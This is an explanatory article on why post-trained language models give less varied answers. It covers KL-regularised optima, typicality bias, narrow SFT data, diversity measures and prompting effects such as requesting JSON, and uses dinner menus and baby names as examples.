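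The same calculation works for the ten dishes from the earlier example. Suppose the starting model names each dish equally often, and people choose between any two dishes in proportion to how many people want each one most, so that they pick pizza over mole 80% of the time.

| Dish | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.5$ | $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pizza | 20% | 33% | 94% |
| Tacos | 15% | 19% | 5.3% |
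| Carbonara | 10% | 8.3% | 0.09% |
| Mole | 5% | 2.1% | 0.00009% |

At $\beta = 0.1$, pizza and tacos make up more than 99% of the answers, although 65% of people want something else most.

When the model writes a whole menu, the reward applies to the list as a whole. Suppose each annotator prefers the menu that contains their favourite dish and tosses a coin if both or neither do. Model B's menu (pizza, tacos, ramen and biryani) then beats Model A's third menu (pizza, carbonara, dal and doro wat) 55% to 45%. If the starting model writes the two equally often and $\beta$ is 0.1, the tuned model writes Model B's menu 88% of the time. Each annotator chose sensibly, but people who want carbonara or dal usually miss out because training applies the majority's choice between two menus to everybody.

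Whether this amplification is bad depends on why annotators disagree. A 60/40 split might mean that 40% of people want dal, or that everybody slightly prefers pizza and sometimes clicks the wrong button. The Bradley–Terry reward is the same in both cases. If the disagreement is noise, favouring the majority answer removes errors, as a vote among several judges does. Slocum and colleagues trained on a dataset in which raters disagree 37% of the time, and they note that much of this is probably noise. Amplification makes most sense for questions of fact and least for matters of taste, such as what to have for dinner.

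### When does one answer dominate?

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, ask whether perfect training would produce varied answers. They divide the optimum for one answer by the optimum for another, which cancels $Z$:

$$\ln \frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_2)} = \ln \frac{\pi_0(y_1)}{\pi_0(y_2)} + \frac{r(y_1) - r(y_2)}{\beta}$$

When two answers start out equally likely, only the gap between their rewards matters, and a weak penalty magnifies its effect. With $\beta = 0.001$, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, a gap of 0.1 makes the better answer more than $10^{43}$ times as likely as the other.

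When the rewards are equal, the last term vanishes, so the starting model's imbalance doesn't change, whatever the value of $\beta$. This is normal in reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, where every correct answer earns 1. If the starting model writes one valid proof 30 times as often as another, the optimum keeps that ratio, even if training reduces wrong answers.

When two dishes differ in both starting probability and reward, the penalty weight $\beta$ decides which matters more. Suppose the starting model suggests pizza ten times as often as mujaddara. Tuning makes them equally likely if mujaddara's reward is higher by $\beta \ln 10$. At $\beta = 1$, this requires 91% of annotators to prefer mujaddara to pizza, but at $\beta = 0.1$ it requires only 56%. A weak penalty can therefore let tuning promote a rare dish that most people like, as well as suppress a common one that most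 people don't.

So one answer dominates the target when reward gaps are large compared with $\beta$, or when rewards tie and the starting model already strongly favours one answer. The target stays varied when the good answers have nearly equal rewards and similar starting probabilities. Menus can easily have equal rewards. Ten different menus of four dishes contain the favourites of 55% of people (pizza, tacos and any two of the five dishes that 10% want), so they tie for the best reward. The formula explains why a model would settle on just one of them, as Model B did, only if the starting model already favoured that menu.

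The formula also describes the end point of perfect training, but developers often stop earlier. In an idealised analysis without a penalty, *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that the log odds between two outcomes change during training in proportion to the difference in their rewards. Shorter training should therefore narrow the range of options less.

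Real training can also narrow a model's outputs more than the formula predicts. GX-Chen and colleagues gave a small Qwen model the same reward for writing either 1 or 2, so the ratio of 1s to 2s should have stayed the same. In all but one run, across many values of $\beta$, the model ended up giving only one of the numbers. Most runs ended on 1, which the starting model preferred. An extreme starting ratio could explain those runs, but not the ones that ended on 2. A likely cause is a feedback loop, in which an answer that happens to come up more often in one batch is reinforced more and then comes up more often in the next.

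GX-Chen and colleagues show that reversing the KL divergence, so that it measures the distance from the starting model to the tuned one, changes the optimum to $\beta\,\pi_0(y)/(\Lambda - r(y))$, where $\Lambda$ makes the probabilities add up to one. They conclude that the direction matters less than the strength of the penalty and the sizes of the rewards, although many researchers expected the reversal to protect variety. But the direction can matter a great deal for rare options. In the example of pizza and dal, the reversed penalty leaves dal with 11% at $\beta = 0.1$ and 1.2% at $\beta = 0.01$, while the usual penalty leaves it with practically nothing. Pizza still dominates, but even at 1.2%, somebody who asks a hundred times will probably see dal.

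Their remedy adds a bonus to the reward for every answer above a quality threshold. The bonus exactly offsets the answer's lower starting probability, so the optimum makes all good answers equally likely. In the test with 1 and 2, many runs then produced both numbers about equally often. The gains were less clear for a small chat model trained to answer creative requests. It gave 4.01 distinct kinds of answer before training, 3.88 to 3.96 after ordinary reinforcement learning, and 4.14 or 4.62 with the bonus, depending on the direction of the penalty. The standard errors are about 0.25, so ordinary training had hardly narrowed this model, and only the 4.62 suggests a real improvement.

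### A preference for familiar text

The calculations so far assume that annotators judge the options themselves, but annotators may also prefer text that sounds familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this *typicality bias* and argue that it is a fundamental cause of mode collapse. Psychologists have long found that people like what they have seen before and tend to believe text that is easy to read.

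A base model's log-probability is a natural measure of how typical a text is, so they write the reward as

$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \ln \pi_0(y) + \varepsilon$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is how good the answer really is, $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias, and $\varepsilon$ depends only on the prompt. Putting this reward into the optimum gives

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y) \exp\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \ln \pi_0(y)}{\beta}\right) = \pi_0(y)^{\,1 + \alpha/\beta} \exp\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

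The $\varepsilon$ cancels because it is the same for every answer. If $\alpha$ is positive, training raises the starting distribution to a power above one. Among answers of equal quality, this has the same effect as lowering the temperature over whole answers. For example, if a starting model suggests pizza 60% of the time and dal 40%, and the two are equally good, an exponent of 2 changes the 60/40 split to 69/31, and an exponent of 5 changes it to 88/12. Without the bias, training would leave the split at 60/40.

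To estimate $\alpha$, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating and tested whether the more typical answer was rated more helpful. The estimate was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. An answer one standard deviation more typical than the other had 1.42 to 1.47 times the odds of being rated more helpful. When they used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for correctness, the estimates were 0.46 and 0.49.

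This is good evidence that typical answers get better ratings, but weaker evidence of a bias, because two equally correct answers can still differ in clarity, grammar and completeness. A well-written answer is probably both more likely under a base model and more helpful, so some of $\alpha$ may reflect real quality.

The estimate of $\alpha$ also can't be put directly into the formula, because it is based on the *average* log-probability per token, while the derivation uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For a 100-token answer, the average is the total divided by 100, so with $\beta = 0.1$ and an $\alpha$ of 0.57, the exponent is about 1.06. That is still enough to matter for long texts, whose probabilities can differ by many orders of magnitude. For example, a ratio of $10^{20}$ would grow to about $10^{21}$. Without the division by 100, the exponent would be 6.7, but that would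 apply only to one-token answers, and only if people judging single words were as biased as people judging HelpSteer's answers.

An appendix to *Verbalized Sampling* reports how often five base models gave the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one in four preference datasets. The rates ranged from 51.6% to 61.7%, and with 2,500 pairs per dataset, the lowest is within sampling error of chance. These comparisons don't hold correctness constant, and GPT-4 supplied the judgements in one of the datasets, so they add little evidence about human bias.

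If typicality bias exists, collecting more preferences of the same kind won't remove it. Skobelev and colleagues point out that even a perfectly estimated reward would preserve the bias, because it is part of what annotators prefer. But typicality bias can't explain narrowing that happens before anyone compares answers, and SFT, which comes before those comparisons, accounts for most of the diversity loss in the Olmo models.

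### Copying a narrow set of examples

SFT narrows outputs in a simpler way. It raises the probability of the example answers, and a model fits them best when its probabilities match how often each kind of answer occurs. If 90 of 100 example menus begin with pizza, a model that fits them perfectly begins with pizza 90% of the time. This can happen even if nobody prefers pizza, because the people or models who wrote the examples may just have thought of it first.

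Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, separate what an answer is about from how it is written. With $x$ for the request and $z$ for the subject of the answer, the probability of an answer is

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_z R(z \mid x)\, Q(y \mid x, z)$$

where $R$ gives the probability of each subject and $Q$ the probability of the wording once the subject is fixed. Developers mostly want SFT to change $Q$, so that the model gives clear and helpful answers. But imitation changes $R$ as well, and the examples may cover far fewer subjects than the web text from which the base model learned.

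If so, models that fit the examples more closely should produce less varied output. Springer and colleagues asked models for stories and had a language model label eight attributes, including the main character's name, the location and the genre. The better a fine-tuned model predicted held-out example answers, the lower the entropy of these labels. Variety also fell as the number of training examples increased.

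Larger models fit the examples better, which may explain why larger chatbots often gave fewer distinct answers on NoveltyBench. Among Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, larger base models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, but the pattern reversed in the finished models. The finished models had also been through preference tuning, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of imitation. The results on fit are better evidence because they come from the researchers' own fine-tuning runs.

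### What happens when researchers change the training?

Slocum and colleagues blame the KL penalty for the loss of variety, while *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* blames the pursuit of reward and describes the penalty as merely opposing it. The formula supports the latter, since removing the penalty altogether would leave no reason to produce anything but the best-scoring answer. The case against the penalty is that it combines two separate jobs:

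$$-\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = H(\pi) + \sum_y \pi(y) \ln \pi_0(y)$$

The entropy $H(\pi)$ rewards variety, while the other term rewards answers to which the starting model gives high probability. A developer who raises $\beta$ to get more variety therefore also keeps the tuned model closer to the starting model.

*Soft Preference Learning*, the method that Slocum and colleagues propose, gives the two terms separate weights. If $\eta$ is the weight on entropy and $\beta$ stays on the other term, the optimum becomes

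$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)^{\beta/\eta} \exp\left(\frac{r(y)}{\eta}\right)$$

Setting $\eta$ equal to $\beta$ gives ordinary RLHF or DPO. In the 60/40 example with $\beta = 0.1$, doubling the entropy weight $\eta$ to 0.2 lowers pizza's share from 98.3% to 88.4%, and setting it to 1 restores the 60/40 split.

Mistral 7B fine-tuned this way offered a better trade-off between quality and diversity than ordinary DPO sampled at higher temperatures, on all nine combinations of three quality measures and three diversity measures. It also did better on hard mathematics problems when given many attempts. On the hardest school problems, 84 of its attempts did as well as 128 from ordinary DPO. Ordinary DPO was better on easy and medium problems.

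The result shows that much of the variety can be recovered, but it gives little evidence about what caused the loss. The new optimum is the DPO distribution at a higher temperature, applied to whole answers instead of single tokens. A higher temperature evens out the distribution whether majority preferences, typicality bias or narrow examples made it lopsided. The best results also came from settings well short of proportional representation, because quality fell as $\eta$ grew.

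*Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) keeps the DPO loss but changes which answers the model learns from. It samples many answers to a prompt and scores them with a reward model. Ordinary DPO would compare the best answer with the worst. This method instead trains the model to prefer the most unusual of the good answers to the most common of the bad ones.

In one test, Llama 3.1 8B had to invent a person with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation, in JSON. Every correctly formatted answer earned the same reward. "Offline" training uses pairs collected in advance, and "online" training draws new pairs from the model as it changes. The last column is the product of the other two, which is the average number of different values per attribute in 10,000 attempts.

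| Training | Valid answers | Different values per valid answer | Different values in 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 46% | 24% | about 1,100 |
| DPO, offline | 99% | 20% | about 2,000 |
| Diverse version, offline | 99% | 45% | about 4,400 |
| DPO, online | 100% | 8.5% | about 850 |
| Diverse version, online | 100% | 54% | about 5,400 |

The table clearly shows that online DPO narrowed the model, since the number of different values fell even though valid answers doubled. Equal rewards should have preserved the mix of valid answers, so this is another case, like the test with 1 and 2, where training narrowed outputs more than the optimum requires. Lanchantin and colleagues note that online training is prone to this because a model that becomes repetitive also produces repetitive training data. The table doesn't show the same narrowing for offline DPO.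 Its share of different values fell from 24% to 20%, but this share naturally falls as the number of valid answers grows, and the trained model gave twice as many.

The diverse version used the same loss and the same $\beta$ of 0.1 in both settings, and in online training it produced over six times as many different values as DPO. When the model listed keywords for a story, the method gave 74.6% more variety than DPO, with a 6.4% lower quality score. A weak penalty therefore need not narrow outputs if the comparisons favour unusual answers. In effect, the method reverses typicality bias by making $\alpha$ negative. This confirms that linking preference to typicality can change variety a great deal, but not that human annotators' bias is strong enough to cause the usual loss of variety.

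*Annotation-anchored training*, by Springer and colleagues, tests the explanation that narrow examples cause the narrowing. During pretraining, each document begins with a short description of its topic, field, events and people. During SFT, each example answer also has a description, but the researchers leave it out of the training loss. The model therefore learns how to write an answer on a given subject without learning which subjects are most common in the examples. Given a request, it first writes a description and then an answer to match.

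Models trained this way lost about one-sixth as much diversity as models trained with ordinary SFT. On the story test, the 2.5-billion-parameter version closed about 85% of the gap between the fine-tuned and base models. Diversity also increased when models fit the examples more closely or trained on more of them, whereas under ordinary SFT it decreased.

Of the three methods, this one gives the most specific evidence about a cause. The model still learned from the same kind of example answers, but most of the diversity loss disappeared when it stopped copying their choice of subjects. Writing a description first might also help by acting as a plan, but planning alone probably isn't the explanation. When Springer and colleagues had ordinary chat models brainstorm before writing, a large gap to the base models remained.

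The method requires annotated pretraining data, so developers can't simply apply it to a finished model. It also protects the choice of subjects only during SFT. If later preference tuning rewarded the whole output, descriptions that lead to popular answers would get higher rewards than the rest, and a low $\beta$ could narrow the subjects again.

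## How much of the lost variety was worth keeping?

Less of the lost variety was worth keeping than a raw diversity score suggests, though the share differs widely from task to task. A base model's variety includes wrong answers, off-topic items and nonsense, so training can improve quality and lower diversity by removing them.

Suppose a base model continues the line "Ideas for dinner:" with eight entries: pizza, tacos, dal, ramen, "preheat the oven", "Thursday", "subscribe for more" and "a garage". After fine-tuning, it lists only the four dishes.

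| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Effective number of entries | 8 | 4 |
| Precision | 50% | 100% |
| Coverage of the ten dishes | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Weighted coverage | 55% | 55% |

The effective number has halved, but no dinner options have been lost. If the tuned list had dropped ramen too, most of the lost entries would still be useless, but 10% of people would have lost their favourite. The effective number doesn't distinguish a real dinner, such as ramen, from an invalid entry, such as "Thursday", so an evaluator has to check the entries before measuring their variety.

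### Counting only the good answers

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, build this check into the measure. They define *effective semantic diversity* as the diversity among outputs that meet a quality threshold. For $K$ answers to one request, the simplest version is

$$\text{Effective semantic diversity} = \frac{\text{number of different valid answers}}{K}$$

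Their main test used 108 open-ended programming tasks. Each described some input, such as a list of number pairs, and asked for a function that did anything at all with it. A program counted as valid if it ran without errors and returned something for every test input, and two programs counted as the same if they returned the same outputs on every test. The researchers collected 32 programs per task from base, SFT, DPO and reinforcement-learning versions of models in the Llama and Tülu families.

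Preference tuning made the programs less varied than SFT did by the usual measures of wording, code structure and embedding distance. On effective semantic diversity, the models trained with reinforcement learning scored clearly higher than the SFT models (p = 0.004), while DPO's smaller advantage over SFT could be due to chance (p = 0.27). Among valid programs, the preference-tuned models generally produced more duplicates than the SFT models, but they scored higher overall because they wrote so many more valid programs.

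A made-up example shows how all of these results can hold at once. Someone asks two versions of a model for one dinner idea, ten times each. The earlier version gives four different dishes and six different nonsense answers. The later version gives ten valid answers: pizza three times, tacos and ramen twice each, and dal, sushi and biryani once each.

| | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
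| Different answers of any kind | 10 | 6 |
| Different valid answers | 4 | 6 |
| Pairs of valid answers that differ | 100% | 89% |

The later version looks narrower in the first and third rows and broader in the second. A user who asks ten times is better off with the later version. With more requests that advantage may disappear, because the earlier version hasn't yet repeated a dish and may have many more to offer. Shypula and colleagues compared models at 32 attempts and call for research on whether some models run out of new programs sooner than others.

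Their standard for validity is also low. A function that ignores its input and always returns 1 passes, and one that always returns 2 counts as a different valid program. The test therefore mainly shows that preference-tuned models produce working code more reliably.

### The same test on stories

Stories have no such test, so Shypula and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini rate their quality and the similarity of pairs of them. Each pair's score is the quality of one story, times the quality of the other, times their dissimilarity. These are the averages for the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 and its base model on 100 story prompts, without examples in the prompt and on a scale up to 100:

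| Version | Quality | Dissimilarity | Effective semantic diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 32 | 70 | 9.9 |
| SFT | 59 | 60 | 19.8 |
| DPO | 89 | 31 | 18.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 91 | 25 | 19.0 |

SFT doubled the score because the stories became much better and only slightly more alike. After SFT, quality kept rising while dissimilarity fell by more than half, so the score changed little. In the 70-billion-parameter model, however, effective diversity fell from 22.8 after SFT to 16.0 after reinforcement learning, below the base model's 18.0.

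The paper's statistical summary reports a large advantage for reinforcement learning over SFT on stories, but the scores in its appendix don't show one for Tülu 3. Across model versions and prompt formats, those scores average 18.7 after reinforcement learning and 19.4 after SFT. The near tie also depends on the scoring formula, which counts quality twice. If it counted quality once, the SFT version in the table would score about 35 and the final version about 23. So preference tuning can raise the variety of good outputs, and the code results are better evidence of this than the story results. For stories, whether it does depends on how much quality a reader would give up for variety.

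Larger models also scored somewhat higher than smaller ones on effective semantic diversity, for both code and stories. Part of the smaller models' lead on NoveltyBench may therefore have come from poor answers, though probably not in the Gemma 2 family.

### Removed errors and lost alternatives

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* compares 13 versions of Olmo 3 and gives a rough estimate of how much of the lost variety came from removing wrong answers. On six tasks with checkable answers, it measures the embedding distance among all 16 outputs to a prompt, then among only the correct ones. If training had only removed errors, the correct answers would be as varied after training as before, so any drop in variety among them is real narrowing.

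| Task | Share of the drop that persists among correct answers |
|---|---|
| IFEval (requests with format rules, such as a word limit) | 83.4% |
| Mathematics (three sets of problems) | 57–64% |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 38% |
| HumanEval (short Python programs) | under 10% |

IFEval is probably the closest of these to a menu. An answer is correct if it obeys the format rules, so its content can be almost anything, much as a request for five dinners in JSON fixes the format but not the dinners. Most of the variety lost on IFEval was among correct answers.

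The HumanEval figure is the least reliable because the base model solved only 14% of the 164 problems even once in 16 attempts. Its variety among correct programs was therefore measured on at most 23 problems, presumably easy ones, and we don't know how varied its correct answers to the rest would have been.

The result for code also depends on the measure. When the researchers compared the structure of correct MBPP programs instead of their embeddings, the average difference fell from 0.93 in the base model to 0.59 in the final Think model. A text embedding can miss the difference between a loop and a recursive function, which a programmer choosing between two solutions would notice.

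Variety can be useful even among wrong answers. The base model solved 56% of a set of school mathematics problems at the first attempt, but 80% when the researchers took the most common of its 16 answers, because its wrong answers differed from one another while its correct answers agreed. The final Think model gained only 0.4 points from the same procedure. It already solved about 93% at the first attempt, so the loss of variety did little harm on these problems.

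Nobody can split the loss this way for stories or contested values, because there are no wrong answers to remove. Some of Olmo's largest losses of diversity were on tasks of this kind. Even where the split is possible, it doesn't show which options disappeared or who wanted them.

### Which part of an answer should vary?

Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Output Homogenization is Task Dependent*, argue that both "different" and "too similar" mean something only relative to a kind of task. They distinguish eight kinds:

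| Kind of request | Example | What should vary |
|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | The largest Spanish-speaking country | Nothing |
| Several correct answers | Any Spanish-speaking country | The answer |
| Random choice | A roll of an imaginary die | The outcome |
| Problem with one solution | The number of divisors of 196 | The method |
| Problem with many solutions | A comfortable room that uses little energy | The solution |
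| Encyclopedia question | Why Isaac Newton is famous | The factual perspective |
| Creative writing | A riddle | Creative elements, such as genre or theme |
| Advice or opinion | A Mother's Day gift | The view or perspective |

Sorting requests takes judgement. The first example has two defensible answers, since Mexico has the most people and Argentina the most land. The wording matters in the second, because a request for "one Spanish-speaking country" leaves open how often each country should come up, so favouring the best-known ones may be acceptable. A die roll, however, should give each number equally often, so usually getting a four is an error.

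The researchers tested GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 300 prompts, collecting five answers per prompt with each method. They found no existing prompts for the fifth kind, which would include many requests for policy ideas. On questions with only one correct answer, general instructions to answer differently produced about two different answers on average, so at least one was wrong. When the instructions specified what should vary for that kind of task, the models kept to one answer. On mathematics problems, the specific instructions produced two or three different solution methods in five attempts, while the general ones had little effect.

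Jain and colleagues also dispute that more variety has to mean lower quality. When they measured variety by vocabulary and quality with a reward model, more varied answers scored much worse. When they instead counted differences that matter for the task and graded answers against a checklist written for each prompt, the drop in quality almost disappeared. Because they changed both measures at once, the comparison can't show which one had created the apparent trade-off. The checklist grades run only from 1 to 5, which may hide small losses. The three models that wrote the answers also judged their variety, and their judgments matched human labels 79% of the time.

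In Dhingra's framework, *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, whether variation is good depends on which of four purposes an answer serves. When the purpose is to be useful or creative, variation brings new ideas (magic). In factual answers, variation means error or invention (madness). For safety, sameness is good because a model should refuse a dangerous request however someone phrases it (heaven). When answers represent society, sameness is harmful because it leaves groups of people out (sin).

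One request often serves several of these purposes, and they can conflict. A company may treat inconsistent answers to the same question as a compliance failure, but a customer looking for ideas would welcome them. Dhingra also cites evidence that reward models trained for safety penalise African American English, so training for one purpose can harm another. Her framework identifies such conflicts but gives no rule for settling them.

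### Medical options, books and baby names

Jain's categories help to identify what should vary in a menu, and Dhingra's purposes help to explain why.

When someone asks for ways to treat back pain, the safety advice should stay fixed while the treatments vary, as in Dhingra's example of chronic pain. Each menu should contain that variety. Differences between menus are mostly a fault, because if physiotherapy appears in only half of them, half the patients who ask once won't see it. Ideally, a menu covers the accepted treatments and hardly changes when someone with the same symptoms repeats the request. A clinical guideline would make a suitable reference set for those treatments. Menus for different patients may differ for good reasons, and Dhingra notes that leaving out age or race can avoid stereotypes but make diagnoses less accurate.

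A book suggestion only has to name a real book, credit the right author and fit the request. Invented novels can raise a diversity score, but no one can read them. When a reader repeats a request, new titles are useful because the reader may have finished the first ones. Ten crime novels are a narrow menu by genre but a good one for someone who asked for crime, so evaluators should measure variety in what the request left open, such as period, setting or author.

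Almost any baby name is valid, so checking validity removes very few names, and nearly all narrowing is a real loss. The social purpose of variety also matters most here, because a model that offers mainly English names to parents who haven't mentioned their background leaves out names that many families want. Birth records could supply a reference set of names and weights for them.

A quality threshold can also go wrong with names. Suppose a language model rates each name for appeal, and the evaluator discards those below 6 out of 10. If the model prefers familiar names, as human raters may prefer familiar text, many Yoruba or Korean names will score below 6. If those names disappeared after tuning, the evaluator would count that as quality control, even though parents who wanted them would no longer be offered them. The threshold should test only whether an option is real, safe and relevant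 to the request. How much people like the option should instead affect the weight it gets in the measure.

### Measures to report in pairs

Studies should report validity alongside coverage, because a model could score well on validity by repeating one valid option and on coverage by listing everything, valid or not. These two measures suit menus with a reference set, such as medical options and baby names.

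Where no such list exists, as with stories or gift ideas, evaluations should report average quality alongside the effective number of valid options, because a model can score well on quality alone by repeating its best answer and on the effective number alone by producing varied nonsense.

Multiplying quality and variety into a single score hides the trade-off between them. Tülu's SFT version and its final version scored almost the same on effective semantic diversity (19.8 and 19.0), but the SFT version wrote varied stories of middling quality, while the final version wrote better stories that were much alike. A reader who wants ten ideas for a plot may well prefer the SFT version.

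## Do list requests, data formats and diversity prompts change the result?

Yes, and some of them change it a lot. Asking for several options in one list, or for another option with the earlier ones still in the context, yields more variety than repeating the same request separately. Asking for the answer in a format that a program can read makes it slightly more conventional. Instructions such as "be unusual" often replace one common answer with another.

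### Ten options, three ways

Someone who wants ten dinner ideas can send ten separate requests for one idea each, send one request for ten, or ask for one at a time in a chat that includes the earlier suggestions. If $c$ is the request and $y_i$ is the $i$-th option, separate requests draw every option from the same distribution, $P(y_i \mid c)$. The other two methods draw from $P(y_i \mid c, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$, so each option depends on the ones before it.

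Suppose a model suggests pizza 70% of the time, tacos 20% and dal 10%. Ten separate requests would produce seven pizzas on average. Within a list, the model rarely repeats an item, because the lists in its training data rarely do. Once it has written "pizza", tacos and dal divide the remaining probability between them, and tacos have a two-in-three chance of coming next. This process varies the items within a list but makes separate lists similar, because the model can't see its earlier lists to avoid repeating them. If it wrote two-dish lists this way, 95% of them would contain pizza, and 64% would consist of pizza and tacos.

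Troshin, Fokkens and colleagues (2025), in *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses*, compared the three methods on school mathematics problems that have one correct answer but several ways to reach it. They used five Qwen3 models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. Another model reduced each solution to its arithmetic steps, and the researchers calculated what share of the steps in a set of solutions were distinct. These are averages over the five models:

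| Way of asking | Usable solutions | Distinct word sequences | Distinct arithmetic steps | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate requests | 4.7 | 41% | 36% | 91% |
| One request for several | 3.1 | 70% | 61% | 87% |
| One at a time, earlier ones shown | 4.8 | 65% | 63% | 85% |

The middle row overstates diversity because the request for several solutions didn't specify how many, and the models wrote fewer than they did across separate requests. If all the solutions in a set were identical, the share of distinct steps would be 50% with two solutions but only 20% with five. The last row is better evidence because its sets are about as large as those from separate requests. In each row, most of the lost accuracy comes from one model that fell to 73%, while the others stayed within four points of their usual accuracy.

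The names of physicists and poets that Kirsten and colleagues collected showed the same pattern, and they are closer to menu options than mathematics solutions are. The request method also affects speed and the number of calls. A list takes a single call, separate requests can run at the same time, and each sequential request can start only after the previous one finishes.

### Asking for JSON

Apps usually request answers in a format that a program can read, such as JSON, which puts each value in a labelled field. Parikh (2026), in *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, tested whether this changes the answer. The study repeated an early version of the One-Word Census, with 44 models and 31 categories, and changed only the final instruction, from a request for one word to a request for JSON, one of three other data formats (XML, YAML and CSV), or an answer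 in square brackets. Each model answered every request four times. Parikh calculated surprisal against the other models' answers in the same format, so lower values again mean more conventional answers.

| Requested format | Change in average surprisal (bits) | Share of "serendipity" when asked to pick a word |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chat | (baseline) | 41% |
| JSON | −0.22 | 64% |
| XML | −0.23 | 59% |
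| YAML | −0.09 | 65% |
| CSV | −0.09 | 52% |
| Square brackets | +0.13 | 41% |

Under JSON, average surprisal fell from 1.80 to 1.58 bits, so a typical answer was about 16% more probable among the other models' answers. The models picked 36 different words instead of 52. The changes for YAML and CSV could be chance, but the increase for brackets probably isn't. The surprisal changes exclude models that often failed to produce the requested format, because a broken reply can look like an original answer.

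The models differed widely around the average. Only six of the 44 changed by more than chance would explain, and all six became more conventional. DeepSeek V3.2 fell from 2.63 bits to 1.32. Models that already gave the usual answers barely changed.

Asking for JSON mostly strengthened existing favourites. The most common answer stayed the same in 28 of the 31 categories, and the exceptions were categories without a strong favourite, such as insects, where butterfly replaced ant. But the format did change individual models' answers. Parikh took 144 cases in which a model had kept giving an uncommon answer in chat, and asked again 20 times in each format. JSON significantly shifted 53% of them, and 29% switched to the most common answer. For example, GPT-5.6 Terra named mango as a fruit every time in chat and apple every time in JSON. JSON could also introduce a new favourite, as when Claude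 Fable 5 always gave cerulean as a colour in JSON but never in chat. An option can be missing from an app's menus even if the same model still offers it in chat.

Asking for JSON mainly reduces variety across models. In four attempts, a single model averaged about 1.7 different answers in chat and 1.6 in JSON, so someone who keeps asking the same model loses little variety.

Software can also enforce a format by blocking every token that would break it. On the 36 models that support this, average surprisal was 1.79 bits in chat, 1.56 when the prompt requested JSON and 1.53 when software also enforced it. The request therefore accounts for 0.23 of the 0.26 bits of narrowing.

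Parikh thinks the main cause is post-training for tool use, which teaches models to pass JSON and XML to other programs. Only these two formats reliably narrowed the answers, which supports his explanation. Olmo's tool-use examples support it too, because a fictional word generator in them repeatedly returns "serendipity". But YAML and CSV also raised the share of "serendipity", so ordinary training text probably contributes as well. Testing his explanation would require a model trained without the tool-use examples. Parikh used only one wording per format, and he can only speculate that square brackets widened the range because they resemble a fill-in-the-blank game. He also tested only single words, so the study doesn't show whether a JSON list of ten dinners is less varied than an ordinary list.

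Users can't control some formatting, such as the markers that chat software adds to every request to separate the user's turn from the model's. Yun, An and colleagues found in *The Price of Format* that these markers make the output less diverse for open-ended requests, even at high temperatures.

### Asking for probabilities

Zhang and colleagues proposed a prompting method called *verbalized sampling* along with their theory of typicality bias. The prompt requests five responses, each with a probability, and tells the model to sample them at random from the full distribution. A variant accepts only responses with a probability below 0.10. The model writes these numbers as ordinary text, so they needn't match its actual sampling probabilities.

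In theory, a tuned model gives the most typical reply to any prompt, so it answers a request for a joke with a well-known one but a request for a distribution of jokes with a range of them. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet listed US states with probabilities. Averaged over ten trials, these probabilities closely matched how often each state's name appears in a large collection of training text.

For poems, stories and jokes, the method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much embedding diversity as separate requests. On poems, the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 after DPO kept 67% of its base model's diversity with this method and 24% with separate requests. Smaller models gained less diversity than larger ones, and their quality suffered more.

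Part of this gain comes simply from asking for a list. Zhang and colleagues also had people rate how different pairs of outputs were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| | Separate requests | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |

The plain list produced more than 90% of the improvement for jokes but almost none for stories, so the probabilities seem to matter more for longer texts.

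*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) leaves verbalized sampling out of its main experiments because it did no better than asking for all the answers at once. Its appendix tests simple questions with many valid answers. With up to 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 93% of the valid ones when the prompt asked for them all, and 87% when it also asked for probabilities. The original verbalized sampling prompt covered only 78%, but that may be because it was used as a system prompt. A plain request used the same way covered 76%.

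By contrast, verbalized sampling covered more than plain lists did when Zhang and colleagues tested it on 40 similar questions. They collected 100 answers in batches of 20, which may explain the conflicting results. Separate plain lists tend to start with the same items, while in one long list the model has to move on to new ones. For menus of short items, a single request for a long list is probably the simplest good option.

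### Unusual fruits and famous Victorians

Asking directly for something unusual has a limited effect. When Parikh asked for an unusual fruit rather than just a fruit, the number of different fruits that the models named rose from four to 12. But the top three made up 84% of the answers, with durian alone at 44%. The instruction mostly moved the models from the typical fruit to the typical unusual fruit. It also can't help someone who wants an orange, a common fruit that models rarely name first.

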